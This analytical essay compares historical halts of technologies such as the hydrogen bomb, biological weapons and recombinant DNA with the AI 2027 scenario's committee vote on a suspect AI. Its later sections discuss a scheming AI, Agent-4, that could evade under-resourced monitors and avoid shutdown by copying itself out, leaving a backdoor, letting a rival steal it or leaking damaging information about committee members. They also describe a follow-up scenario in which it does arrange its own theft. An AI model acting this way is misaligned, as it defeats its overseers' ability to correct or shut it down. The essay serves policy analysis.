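The six historical cases are old enough to show what makes a halt last, while the pauses inside AI companies are too recent and most were too short. For each historical case, the table below lists answers to the eight questions from the start, with two answers for fission where Szilard's 1939 attempt differed from Breit's 1940 committee.

| | Fission secrecy, 1939–1940 | Atomic bomb, 1944–1945 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | Biological weapons, 1969–1970 | MIRVs, 1969–1970 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 |
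|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise or decide? | Szilard could only ask; Breit's committee in effect decided | Advised, but not on whether to continue | Advised; Truman decided | Nixon decided | Nixon decided | Asked, with no power to enforce |
| Competitive pressure | Fear of Germany favored the halt | Germany was out; Japan was still fighting | Strong | Weak | Strong | Mostly over credit |
| Value to own side | Uncertain | Very high | High, but disputed | Low | High | High |
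| Substitute | Research continued in private | Invasion or more conventional bombing | Better fission bombs | Nuclear weapons | Single-warhead missiles, if both sides gave up missile defences | Other experiments |
| Danger | Doubtful in 1939, more plausible by 1940 | Clear to those who knew of the bomb | Clear if used, disputed if only owned | Clear, though Nixon overstated it | Predictable, but years away | Possible but unproven |
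| Time | Weeks in 1939, months in 1940 | Eight months | Three months | Six months | About a year | Seven months |
| Did it hold? | Not in 1939; yes from 1940 | No halt | No halt | Yes, apart from the CIA's small stock | No halt | Yes, until rules replaced it |
| Rival's response | Germany seems not to have noticed; a Soviet physicist did | Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 | Soviet superbomb in 1955 | Secret Soviet expansion | Soviet MIRVs from 1974 | No rival state |

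The halts that held were the censorship of fission papers from 1940, the American renunciation of biological weapons, and the recombinant DNA pause. In all three, the people who stopped did not think stopping would give a rival state a serious advantage. Officials did fear this with the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), and they went ahead. But weak pressure from a rival was not enough to produce a halt, since the atomic bomb project continued after the German threat that started it had ended.

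### Two decisions by the same people

The 1969 decisions on biological weapons and MIRVs come closest to a controlled comparison. Nixon and the same advisers considered both, the rival was the Soviet Union each time, and American officials were unsure what it was doing. Members of Congress pressed for restraint on both weapons. So Nixon's authority, the number of governments involved and congressional pressure can hardly explain why he gave up one weapon and kept the other.

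How easily each side could check on the other does not explain why one weapons program stopped and the other continued. Nixon stopped the program whose Soviet counterpart nobody could monitor, and continued the one for which a test ban could have been monitored from outside.

Most of the other differences favored keeping MIRVs. Nixon's advisers valued them more than biological weapons and had no substitute they liked as well, and the Pentagon would fight for missiles but not for biological weapons. Two decisions can't show which of these differences mattered most. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) introduces a case study that traces the decision to a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. This explanation is probably right, but it makes the decision harder to use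 as a guide to others.

Delay also had opposite effects on the two programs, because the germ stockpile weakened during the review while the missile tests continued. If Nixon had ordered the one-year pause he asked Wheeler about, delay would have helped the supporters of a ban instead.

### Value and substitutes

The simplest explanation is that halts held when people did not much want what they were giving up. Recombinant DNA fits this explanation least well, because the scientists who paused the work thought the technique was valuable and were competing to use it. But they gave up only a small part of their research, and only for seven months. The sacrifice in a halt depends on how much it stops and for how long, as well as on the value of the technology, so a short pause in part of a very valuable field can be a smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up a mediocre weapon. The physicists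 of 1940 also sacrificed little, since they gave up only prompt publication.

Perceived value is also unreliable evidence, because officials who want to end a program have a reason to call it useless, and its supporters have a reason to exaggerate. Kissinger's short paper made germ weapons look less controllable than the tests had shown. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker names the Vietnam War as another likely factor in Nixon's decision, because the United States was under intense criticism for using toxic herbicides there. If Nixon was partly responding to that criticism, his low opinion of the weapons was not his only reason for giving them up.

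A halt should be easier when the technology has a good substitute. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that societies can restrict a technology when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. On their account, Americans could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because no conventional weapon was a close substitute. The three run a company that develops AI to automate jobs, so they stand to benefit if people believe that nobody can stop such work.

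The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case for this explanation, because Truman went ahead with it even though the United States already had atomic bombs. His advisers did not trust atomic bombs to make up for a Soviet monopoly on the larger weapon, whereas Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons would deter Soviet biological weapons. A substitute therefore helps a halt hold only if leaders trust it to protect them from a rival that keeps the technology they give up, and engineering estimates like DuBridge's may not persuade them.

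### Authority, numbers and supporters

Authority seems to explain much of the difference, since Oppenheimer's committee could only advise, while Nixon could decide. But Berg's group had no authority over anyone, and by its organisers' account everyone complied. Most of the scientists who would have to stop accepted the reasons for stopping. Authority matters more when the people doing the work disagree with the halt, and even then it may fail, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. People who have authority may also choose not to use it, as when Nixon dropped the idea of pausing the missile tests after Wheeler objected.

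The number of independent actors matters because one defector can ruin a halt. If each of n laboratories independently complies with probability p, the chance that all of them comply is pⁿ. If p is 95 per cent, that chance is 81 per cent for four laboratories, one for each country in Szilard's scheme, and 0.6 per cent for a hundred.

The recombinant DNA pause held even though it covered laboratories in many countries, because the laboratories did not decide independently. The scientists read the same letter, published in the same journals and often depended on the same funders, and each could expect most of the others to wait. Having only a few decision-makers was not enough to secure a halt. Only two governments were close to building hydrogen bombs in 1950 or MIRVs in 1969, and both went on to build them.

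Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home suggests that a halt is hard to maintain when many people have to comply. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but barely slowed the spread of its inventions. Barnett and colleagues write that people smuggled the designs abroad. But Britain was protecting a lead and kept using the machines itself, so its failure is better evidence about keeping secrets from eager buyers than about whether people can stop developing a technology they agree is dangerous.

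The last explanation is that halts succeed when a technology has few committed supporters. That fits biological weapons, but it fits the censorship of 1940 less well, because almost every physicist who submitted a paper wanted it published. Breit protected their credit by promising to preserve their papers' original dates, and Berg later won over Cohen by asking him to sign the group's appeal. People with a stake in a technology may accept a halt if its organisers protect what they care about most.

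Support for a technology can also grow quickly, as it did for the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949 and for gene cloning once there was money to be made from insulin. A halt may therefore be much easier to arrange before an industry or a military service backs the technology.

### Verification

The American halt on biological weapons held even though the United States had no means of checking the Soviets. Missile tests could be monitored, but this did not produce a halt on MIRVs. One side can therefore stop without verification, but verification matters for whether the other side stops too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the Biological Weapons Convention to argue that agreements without credible verification may bring limited security benefits, and the Soviet violations of the convention support this.

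Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a more exact account. They model a state that may arm in secret and another state that watches it and can respond. Leaving out the small discount on the next period's payoffs, an agreement can survive only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheating state would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, since success also reveals the cheating. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

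As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, S be 1 and k be 0.1. If the weapon is worth 5, the agreement can survive when the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the weapon is worth 10, the chance must be at least 89 per cent, and if it is worth more than 11, even certain detection is not enough. A mutual halt is therefore harder to make safe when the technology seems more decisive, even if the inspectors are just as good.

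Better inspections can also be riskier for the inspected country, because inspectors may learn things that would help their government attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information against Saddam Hussein's regime, not because it was hiding weapons. They also find that most Cold War agreements covered arms that each side could monitor by itself. Each side could monitor missile flight tests this way, so a ban on testing MIRVs should have been one of the easier agreements to reach.

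Other obstacles can stop an agreement that both sides could verify. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several, including weak support from senior leaders, attempts to link separate issues, and technology that advances faster than the talks. All three made a ban on MIRVs harder to reach. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can also lead rivals to make agreements with only light monitoring. Governments sometimes hold back without a formal agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris, and notes that arms control works better when there are clear lines to observe. Berg's group had drawn such lines by naming the experiments it wanted stopped.

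A halt also needs less verification when the side that stopped can respond quickly to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats response time as the central question for a pause between the United States and China, because each country would have to act in time if the other secretly advanced. Nixon could accept poor information about Soviet biological weapons because his nuclear weapons were ready for immediate use.

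### Danger to one's own side

The clarity of the threat does not explain well why the Asilomar biologists stopped while the United States went ahead with MIRVs. Kissinger knew by June 1969 how badly Soviet copies could threaten American silos, whereas the danger at Asilomar was much less certain.

A scientist who stopped working with recombinant bacteria immediately removed the risk of an accident in their own laboratory, whatever other laboratories did. Giving up American MIRVs would have protected American silos only if the Soviets had given up theirs too. Supporters of the American hydrogen bomb made the same point about a Soviet one. A clear danger is therefore a stronger reason to stop alone when it comes from one's own work than from a rival's copy of it.

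This distinction fits the cases well, but it was easy to find after reading them. If each of the eight questions had only two possible answers, there would be 256 combinations, of which these cases cover at most six. Several explanations could fit all of these cases and still fail on the next one.

### Two wider surveys

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, described a much longer list he had collected in comments posted as MMMaas. It has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed much further analysis. The list includes subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case would carry over to advanced AI.

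*Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on the project, defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Some cases fit this definition well. Governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. But a country that abandons its own bomb does not stop others from building theirs, so these programs are better evidence of national restraint than of how to halt a technology everywhere.

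The essay also covers delays that nobody chose. Weavers went about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, because no one had seen the opportunity. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. These cases are good evidence that technology does not always arrive as soon as it could, but they do not show that people can stop a technology they know they want.

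AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a narrower criterion. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A government that drops a weapon it considers useless therefore would not count. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had investigated:

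| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local opposition and national politics |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards and the norms behind them |

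AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be powerful, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators tend to be cautious because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Limits on use can also slow development. For example, companies that build fewer nuclear plants learn less about building them cheaply. Scientists have particular influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

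The main doubt about these cases is who would have collected the money. A country might save many lives by infecting volunteers to test a vaccine sooner, but the manufacturer would not necessarily earn much more. AI Impacts therefore cannot say whether the financial incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Norms and regulations also held these technologies back over many years, which is different from a few people stopping one project while a rival catches up.

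A more general objection is that many of the technologies on such lists were unattractive. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, partly concedes this about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, writing that "maybe these just aren't useful". Electric cars are another doubtful example. Maas attributes their decline after the 1900s to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but electric cars would probably have lost anyway because the batteries of the time stored so little energy.

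The objection does not apply to every case. Grace also points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample, but argue that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. They think restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They allow that people may still be able to delay such a technology, and a pause requires only a delay.

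Their rule is hard to test because anyone can look back at an abandoned technology and decide that its advantages could not have been overwhelming. A fair test would use what people expected before they decided whether to pursue a technology. *No True Scotland*, which Maas published on Substack as criticalmaas, similarly warns against choosing historical evidence in ways that make a theory impossible to disprove. Maas's essay on restraint identifies the opposite mistake, assuming that leaders who gave up a technology must have known it would never work.

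### Why the cases give no success rate

The share of these halts that held is not a reliable success rate, because historians and AI researchers did not choose the cases at random. Nuclear weapons changed the world and left huge archives, so they attract far more attention than a project that someone quietly dropped. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Asilomar is famous partly because the pause worked. A set of famous cases can therefore overrepresent either successes or failures, and nobody knows by how much.

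Quiet halts are hard to find. Few people outside biology would know that Berg postponed an experiment in 1971 if the larger pause had not followed. In *No True Scotland*, Maas illustrates this problem with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, people in what is now Peshawar built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, taller than almost anything in Rome, but the towers burned down and left little trace. Abandoned plans disappear even more easily, and secret ones may never have reached an archive.

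Collecting more successes does not solve this, because estimating a success rate also requires counting failures. Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how often people considered stopping but carried on. There may be almost no examples of the most relevant kind. *Explosive growth from AI automation* notes that few technologies in history could have raised economic output tenfold, so there is little record of attempts to regulate one. Hatz still finds historical comparisons useful for showing what may fail and why, which requires less similarity between cases than copying a policy does. The six cases can be used in the same way, even though they are a poor sample.

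A short calculation shows how much the definition of success matters. The rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a few trials, assumes that every underlying rate between zero and one was equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the estimated chance of success in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under a strict definition, a halt succeeds only if a small group of decision-makers stops a technology that its own side considers decisive, while a rival seems close behind, and the technology stays stopped. None of the six cases qualifies, so the estimate is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Under a loose definition, a halt succeeds if it was deliberate and people largely kept to it for as long as they intended. The censorship of 1940, the renunciation of biological weapons and the recombinant DNA pause all qualify, so the estimate is 4/8, or 50 per cent.

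Neither figure is a forecast, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent and alike. Nixon and his advisers made two of the decisions, and a pause in gene splicing is very different from giving up a nuclear weapon. Maas's list leaves out the failures, so treating it as 160 successes in 160 trials would give an estimate of 161/162, or more than 99 per cent. Changing only the definition of success quadruples the estimate for the six cases.

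## The AI 2027 committee compared with the historical bodies

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has more power than most of the historical groups had, and some of its members have more to lose by using it. Several of them run the company that built Agent-4, so they are judging their own system and how they handled the warnings about it. The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, whereas the historical groups usually came close to agreement or left the decision to a president.

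| Body | Members | Power | How it reached a result | Who had to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Eight scientists and engineers at the meeting | Advised | All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they split 6–2 on what to promise | The weapons laboratories, if Truman had agreed |
| Truman's three-man committee, 1949–1950 | The Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission | Advised | Two agreed and the third reluctantly joined them | The Commission, whose chairman had opposed the project |
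| National Security Council, November 1969 | Nixon and fourteen others | Nixon decided | Discussion without a vote | Mainly the Army |
| Asilomar organisers, 1974–1975 | Biologists, including leaders in the technique | Could only ask | Eleven signed the appeal; nearly everyone at the conference backed the rules | The signers and their colleagues |
| Oversight Committee, October 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders and several officials | Decides | 6–4 vote | OpenBrain's staff and its AI systems |

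### Interested members and narrow votes

The General Advisory Committee was probably the most independent of these groups. Several of its members had helped build the atomic bomb and wanted more atomic bombs, but the people campaigning hardest for the Super were not on the committee. At OpenBrain, by contrast, the executives who want to keep using Agent-4 help decide whether it stays on.

The closest historical parallel is the 1974 appeal. Its signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were furthest ahead with gene cloning, and Cohen had just sent Stanford the details for a patent. Their signatures probably made the pause easier to keep, because colleagues could see that the people with the most to lose had accepted it. But OpenBrain's leaders think they might be giving up control of the future, which is much more than the few experiments Cohen and Boyer gave up for several months.

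The government members aren't neutral either. By August, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the White House has drawn up a plan to take other American companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, and has asked the Pentagon how it would attack Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group of officials is planning for an AI that escapes human control. So the officials who join the committee have prepared more for China winning the race than for losing control of Agent-4.

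Narrow votes for restraint have a poor record in the historical cases. In March 1939, Fermi accepted a 2–1 vote to withhold the Columbia papers, but only until he heard about the French results. The Atomic Energy Commission opposed the Super by three to two in November 1949, and by late January two of the three were wavering. The Oversight Committee's majority in AI 2027 is just as fragile, because the vote would be tied if one member changed sides, and the executives who lost still run the company. The majority survives because researchers soon find enough evidence against Agent-4 to persuade the company's leaders.

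The 1949 advice was unanimous, but Truman could ignore it. The Asilomar organisers needed something close to unanimity, because people who disagreed could have carried on working. OpenBrain's committee is somewhere in between, since it can order a slowdown but needs people who opposed the order to carry it out thoroughly. They might not, just as the CIA kept a little shellfish toxin after Nixon's renunciation even though its director knew of the decision. The forgotten toxin did not restore the American weapons program, but a forgotten copy of Agent-4 could be much more dangerous because software can copy itself.

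### Deliberation time and lead

Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949 and approved the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, a little over four months later. The United States tested a superbomb design three years before the Soviet Union did, so the deliberation took about a ninth as long as the eventual lead. The Oversight Committee deliberates for about a month, half as long as its two-month lead.

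Three years is the most generous figure for the American lead, because it measures the lead after Truman went ahead with the Super. If he had refused, the lead would have been at most two months in Herbert York's worst plausible case. Even so, Truman's advisers, unlike OpenBrain's committee, could have taken several more months without much danger.

Deliberation uses up a lead only if work stops in the meantime, and work continued in both cases. Los Alamos continued its modest research on the Super, and OpenBrain continues to use Agent-4. Deliberating is riskier for the committee because an unbuilt hydrogen bomb could not hurt anyone while officials argued about it, whereas Agent-4 runs throughout October and produces about a year of algorithmic progress each week. During a month of discussion, a possibly misaligned AI could influence about four years' worth of progress. If the committee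 switched Agent-4 off for that month and used nothing in its place, it would lose half its lead before voting.

Nobody in 1949 knew how long the American lead was, and some supporters of the Super feared that there was none. If Truman had known that he had up to three years, he could have spent one of them negotiating at little risk. The OpenBrain committee has a much better estimate, which is correct in the story, so it can work out how long it can pause without losing its lead. But that time is so short that the estimate mostly helps the people who want to race.

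### Reasons to expect a slowdown

A misaligned AI threatens its owner first. Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily operation, so a committee member who believes the warnings has a selfish reason to switch it off, whatever DeepCent does. In this respect the committee is closer to the biologists of 1974 than to Truman. Switching off Agent-4 would remove the nearer danger, though it would not protect anyone from a misaligned Chinese system.

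The American government can also make up for some of the lost time. After the vote, it gives OpenBrain other companies' computing power, which leaves OpenBrain with five times as much as DeepCent. None of the historical groups had a comparable way to protect a lead while slowing down. But when the committee votes, other American companies still hold half of the world's computing power, and the transfer works only because their leaders cooperate. A member who votes to slow down is betting that the government can arrange the transfer quickly.

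The committee can also take a partial step. It first locks the memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, so a member can vote to slow down without voting to give up the company's best system. Nobody gave Truman such a complete middle option. Middle options don't always favor restraint, though, and the chief executive's plan to continue at almost full speed is also one. Undecided members may well choose whichever compromise someone has prepared in detail, and the executives have more staff to prepare theirs.

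### Reasons to expect the race to continue

Nixon could easily give up germ weapons because he trusted nuclear weapons to serve the same purpose. The committee has weaker AI systems to fall back on, but it has nothing outside AI that it trusts to protect the country from a rival with better AI. American diplomats in the story have already wondered whether AI might overturn nuclear deterrence. If it did, nuclear weapons would not reassure the committee as they reassured Nixon.

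The evidence is also harder to interpret than it was in most of the historical cases. In 1949 both sides knew roughly what the Super would do to a city and disagreed about whether it was wise to have one, whereas OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether the danger exists. The Asilomar biologists had a similar problem, but they could pause their work without losing much while they learned more. The committee in the scenario may also have more evidence than a real one would. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a note that they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo and no vote.

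None of the historical groups had to worry that the technology would interfere with the decision, although some of their advisers, such as Teller, had an interest in the answer. The AI 2027 committee does have to worry, because Agent-4 monitors OpenBrain's network and could help write reports for the committee. Weaker systems check Agent-4's work, but with 1 per cent of the company's computing power, and a monitor that needs a tenth of the computing power Agent-4 does, they could check only about a tenth of its computation. OpenBrain also uses Agent-4 to help train its own replacement, Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for people to keep up alone.

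The government and OpenBrain agreed in August to build an emergency shutdown system for the datacentres. This would give the committee an advantage that most of the historical groups lacked. Its value depends on whether people can install and test it without help from the AI that runs the company's cybersecurity.

### Critics of the slowdown ending

Some readers who accept most of *AI 2027* think its slowdown ending is too fortunate. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), Max Harms praised the scenario overall but wrote that he did not take the slowdown path very seriously. He doubts that political leaders would worry enough about misalignment. He argues that because they are used to managing people, they would see a misbehaving AI as a reason for better oversight rather than for building a different kind of mind. He expects many warnings, all ambiguous enough that the people in charge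 learn to ignore them.

Harms also objects that if only 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, most people are still not taking it seriously. This is his weakest point, because in the story 20 per cent puts AI at the top of the poll, and politicians respond to issues that lead such polls even when most voters name something else.

His objection about Agent-4 itself is stronger. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 does not try to escape because it expects people to go on trusting it. Harms replies that a system this capable would have read *AI 2027*, seen that a committee might shut it down, and prepared for this by copying itself elsewhere or by arranging some retaliation. (A person who could end up on a real committee has read it too. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance is among its readers.)

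When another reader raised a similar objection online, an AI 2027 author replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much worse at company politics. The committee might also decide, out of Agent-4's sight, to lock the shared memory, leaving it no time to react. The author added that an escape would be very risky for Agent-4 because people might notice, and that if Agent-4 talked the committee out of acting, the result would be the scenario's "race" ending.

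The reader objected that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system responsible for security. Agent-4 could also leave itself a way back into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leak damaging information about committee members who favored caution. The author agreed that these strategies were plausible, though perhaps riskier than they looked, and called the objection the best the team had received. The answer about the race ending is a fair defence of the story, but it concedes the critics' main point. Every way Agent-4 could influence the vote makes the slowdown ending less likely.

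Harms also thinks countries are less able to cooperate than the ending implies. If one side stopped and went back to an older model, he expects the other to overtake it. If both stopped, he expects people who want faster progress to take the models to other countries, and both governments to continue research in secret. He therefore thinks that only a global halt would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to arrange.

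The authors have not defended the slowdown ending as robust. Lifland agreed in an AXRP interview that humanity gets luckier in it than it should, at several points beyond the vote. He thought all the authors would agree that the people in that ending had too little time to be confident that their methods had worked. The committee's vote is therefore only one of several things that have to go right.

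### What the exercises add

Tabletop exercises come closer to the committee's situation than any historical case, because the players argue about AI. But they are artificial, since nobody loses a company or a war by choosing badly. Only some of the most relevant exercises had players choose between racing and slowing down.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep some moves secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included some people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

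The game had no single decisive vote. Players could agree to slow down, but they found it hard to cooperate. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves, and some teams secretly broke agreements. Negotiations near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to satisfy both states. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. In *AI 2027*, the committee and the diplomats have almost no time for any of this.

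An important weakness of these findings is that the frequency of races is partly a product of the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Three of the four authors also ran the games, judged what players' actions achieved and reported the lessons. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. On the other hand, many players came from groups already worried about AI risk, which should have made cooperation easier than it would be among ordinary officials. The players still found it hard to cooperate, which is some evidence that an agreement would not be easy to reach.

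RAND, an American public policy research organisation, has run a larger series of exercises. Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run. In some runs, players take the roles of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security. A group of that size, making a recommendation under pressure, resembles the Oversight Committee fairly well.

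*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players in four runs responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The exercise did not include a choice about whether to slow AI development. At first, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter or forestall further Chinese action, but if an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to contain it. They saw these responses as incompatible. In the second half, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack. The OpenBrain committee faces the same difficulty, because the right policy towards China depends on whether Agent-4 is the greater danger, and the committee has to choose before it knows.

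Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in those four runs, and analysts filled the rest. One run consisted mostly of junior analysts. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how informed people reason than about what a real cabinet would do.

RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario came closer to the committee's choice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learned that China had started a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months, and then that a leading American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted government support. They could recommend racing or seeking an understanding with China, but nobody asked them whether to switch off a suspect AI.

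Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favored more aggressive action. These results support Harms's view that people's prior beliefs would matter a great deal on the committee. They also suggest that whoever chooses the members may largely decide the vote.

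The AI Futures Project's own games may be the best evidence, because they were a source for *AI 2027*. They seem to have posed something close to the committee's choice. The author who answered the online objection said that none of the reader's suggested strategies for Agent-4 had come up in the team's games, though this might reflect a lack of imagination among the players. In its review, MIRI asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the games ended. A count of how often players slowed down would be useful, even though people who join such a game are probably more worried about AI than most officials. Without that count, the games show only that the team found its story plausible after playing many versions of it.

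### Several near-equal companies

Later scenarios give the decision to different people. Steven Veld wrote one in early 2026 with the AI Futures Project's help, and Lifland recommended it to AXRP. In that scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. The warnings are also more visible. One competitor's AI removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die.

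When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders OpenBrain's AI and a competitor's to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. After a week the results are still ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to shut it down and lets the competitor's model, Elara-3, keep running under strict controls. The President later has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to the competitor.

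A close competitor therefore makes the decision easier for a government and harder for a company. The country loses less by shutting down Agent-4 because it has a substitute in Elara-3. OpenBrain would lose its position to the competitor, so its leaders have even less reason to stop voluntarily. But the shutdown comes too late, because Agent-4 has foreseen it and let Chinese hackers steal a copy, much as critics of the original ending said it would. By November the United States has fallen behind China.

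### A verified deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the central agreement as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The ten years are for solving alignment and spreading AI's power more widely. Society still changes greatly during the delay, and only 8 per cent of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s.

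OpenBrain's committee asks whether it can give up part of a two-month lead. A president considering Plan A has to ask instead whether both countries can detect cheating and respond in time. If they can, neither needs a large lead to stop safely. The closest historical case is the test ban that the 1952 disarmament panel wanted Truman to offer, although a missile or bomb test is much easier to detect from abroad than a new algorithm.

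One reader of the announcement objected that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspectors of large datacentres would miss. An author replied that the plan also includes serious attempts to slow research on algorithms. Another reader asked what would keep the agreement stable once both governments knew of such an algorithm and could use it secretly. Someone else preferred to restrict the supply of computing power, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The authors include a longer halt as an alternative and acknowledge that it might be better than Plan A.

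### Whether one company still leads

Lifland told AXRP that the team gave the story a single leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. Other companies had closed much of the gap by publication, but changing the story would have meant rewriting most of it. He now expects a close race, and thinks the team could have foreseen one if it had realised that computing power would remain spread among several companies.

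The evidence from late 2026 supports him. OpenAI cancelled one model in September and still had the second-ranked public model in November, just behind Anthropic's. The two companies also independently found weaknesses in internet cryptography using unreleased models. Both keep their strongest models private, so public rankings can't show which company is ahead. But nothing in the public record looks like OpenBrain's clear lead over its American competitors.

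A committee at one company would therefore control much less than the Oversight Committee does. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance of voting to slow down, all three would do so only one time in eight. In practice they would watch one another, so their votes would not be independent and the real chance could be higher or lower. Lifland thinks close competition could worsen the race, because American companies would distrust one another as well as China. But close competition would also make it harder for a company to keep its most capable systems secret for months, so officials and the public might see the warnings sooner.

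Many people inside the companies also seem to have concluded that acting alone would not work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that they were asking the American government to help build a slowdown plan. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow development alone. Their statement asked for an international effort to create the technical and political means of controlling the pace, but did not call for a pause.

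Their argument is stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same.
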